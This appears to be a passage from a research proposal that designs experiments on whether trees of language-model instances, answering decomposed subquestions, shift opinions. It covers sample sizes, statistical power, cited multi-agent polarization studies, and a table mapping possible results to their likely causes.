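Testing every combination of three shapes, three sets of subquestions and three lengths of answer requires 27 versions of the tree. With 40 questions and five runs of each, the experiment needs 5,400 trees and 70,200 nodes. This is feasible with a language model. With people working for 15 minutes at each node, it would take 17,550 hours, so a human experiment would have to focus on one or two comparisons. Twenty trees of 13 people would take 65 hours, not much more than Ought's relay took.

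Researchers would need many runs because individual results vary a lot. If shifts in a tree varied as much as those in the September simulation, it would take about 62 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points on the same scale. Researchers should also repeat the test with several models, because the six that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues compared differed so much.

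Researchers should measure ratings and also count the arguments, doubts and sources that survive at each level of the tree. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a few agents with fixed views influenced the rest of their group, and the agents' written reasons became much more alike even where their numerical opinions moved only moderately. Researchers should also keep the tone of the material constant. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), agents with stronger starting positions also received more emotional reasons for them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an opinion from the effect of its wording.

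The comparisons could then point to the cause of any shift.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| One instance with more time moves as far as the tree | Longer thought, with no added effect from the tree |
| The majority vote is more one-sided, but the average rating stays the same | The voting rule |
| The tree moves outwards with its own subquestions but not with neutral ones | The choice of subquestions |
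| Deeper trees move further than shallow trees of the same size | Leans or evidence counted again at each level |
| The shift shrinks when replies include confidence, reasons and sources | Doubts and shared sources lost on the way up |
| The discussion moves outwards but the tree doesn't | Something that requires members to respond to one another |
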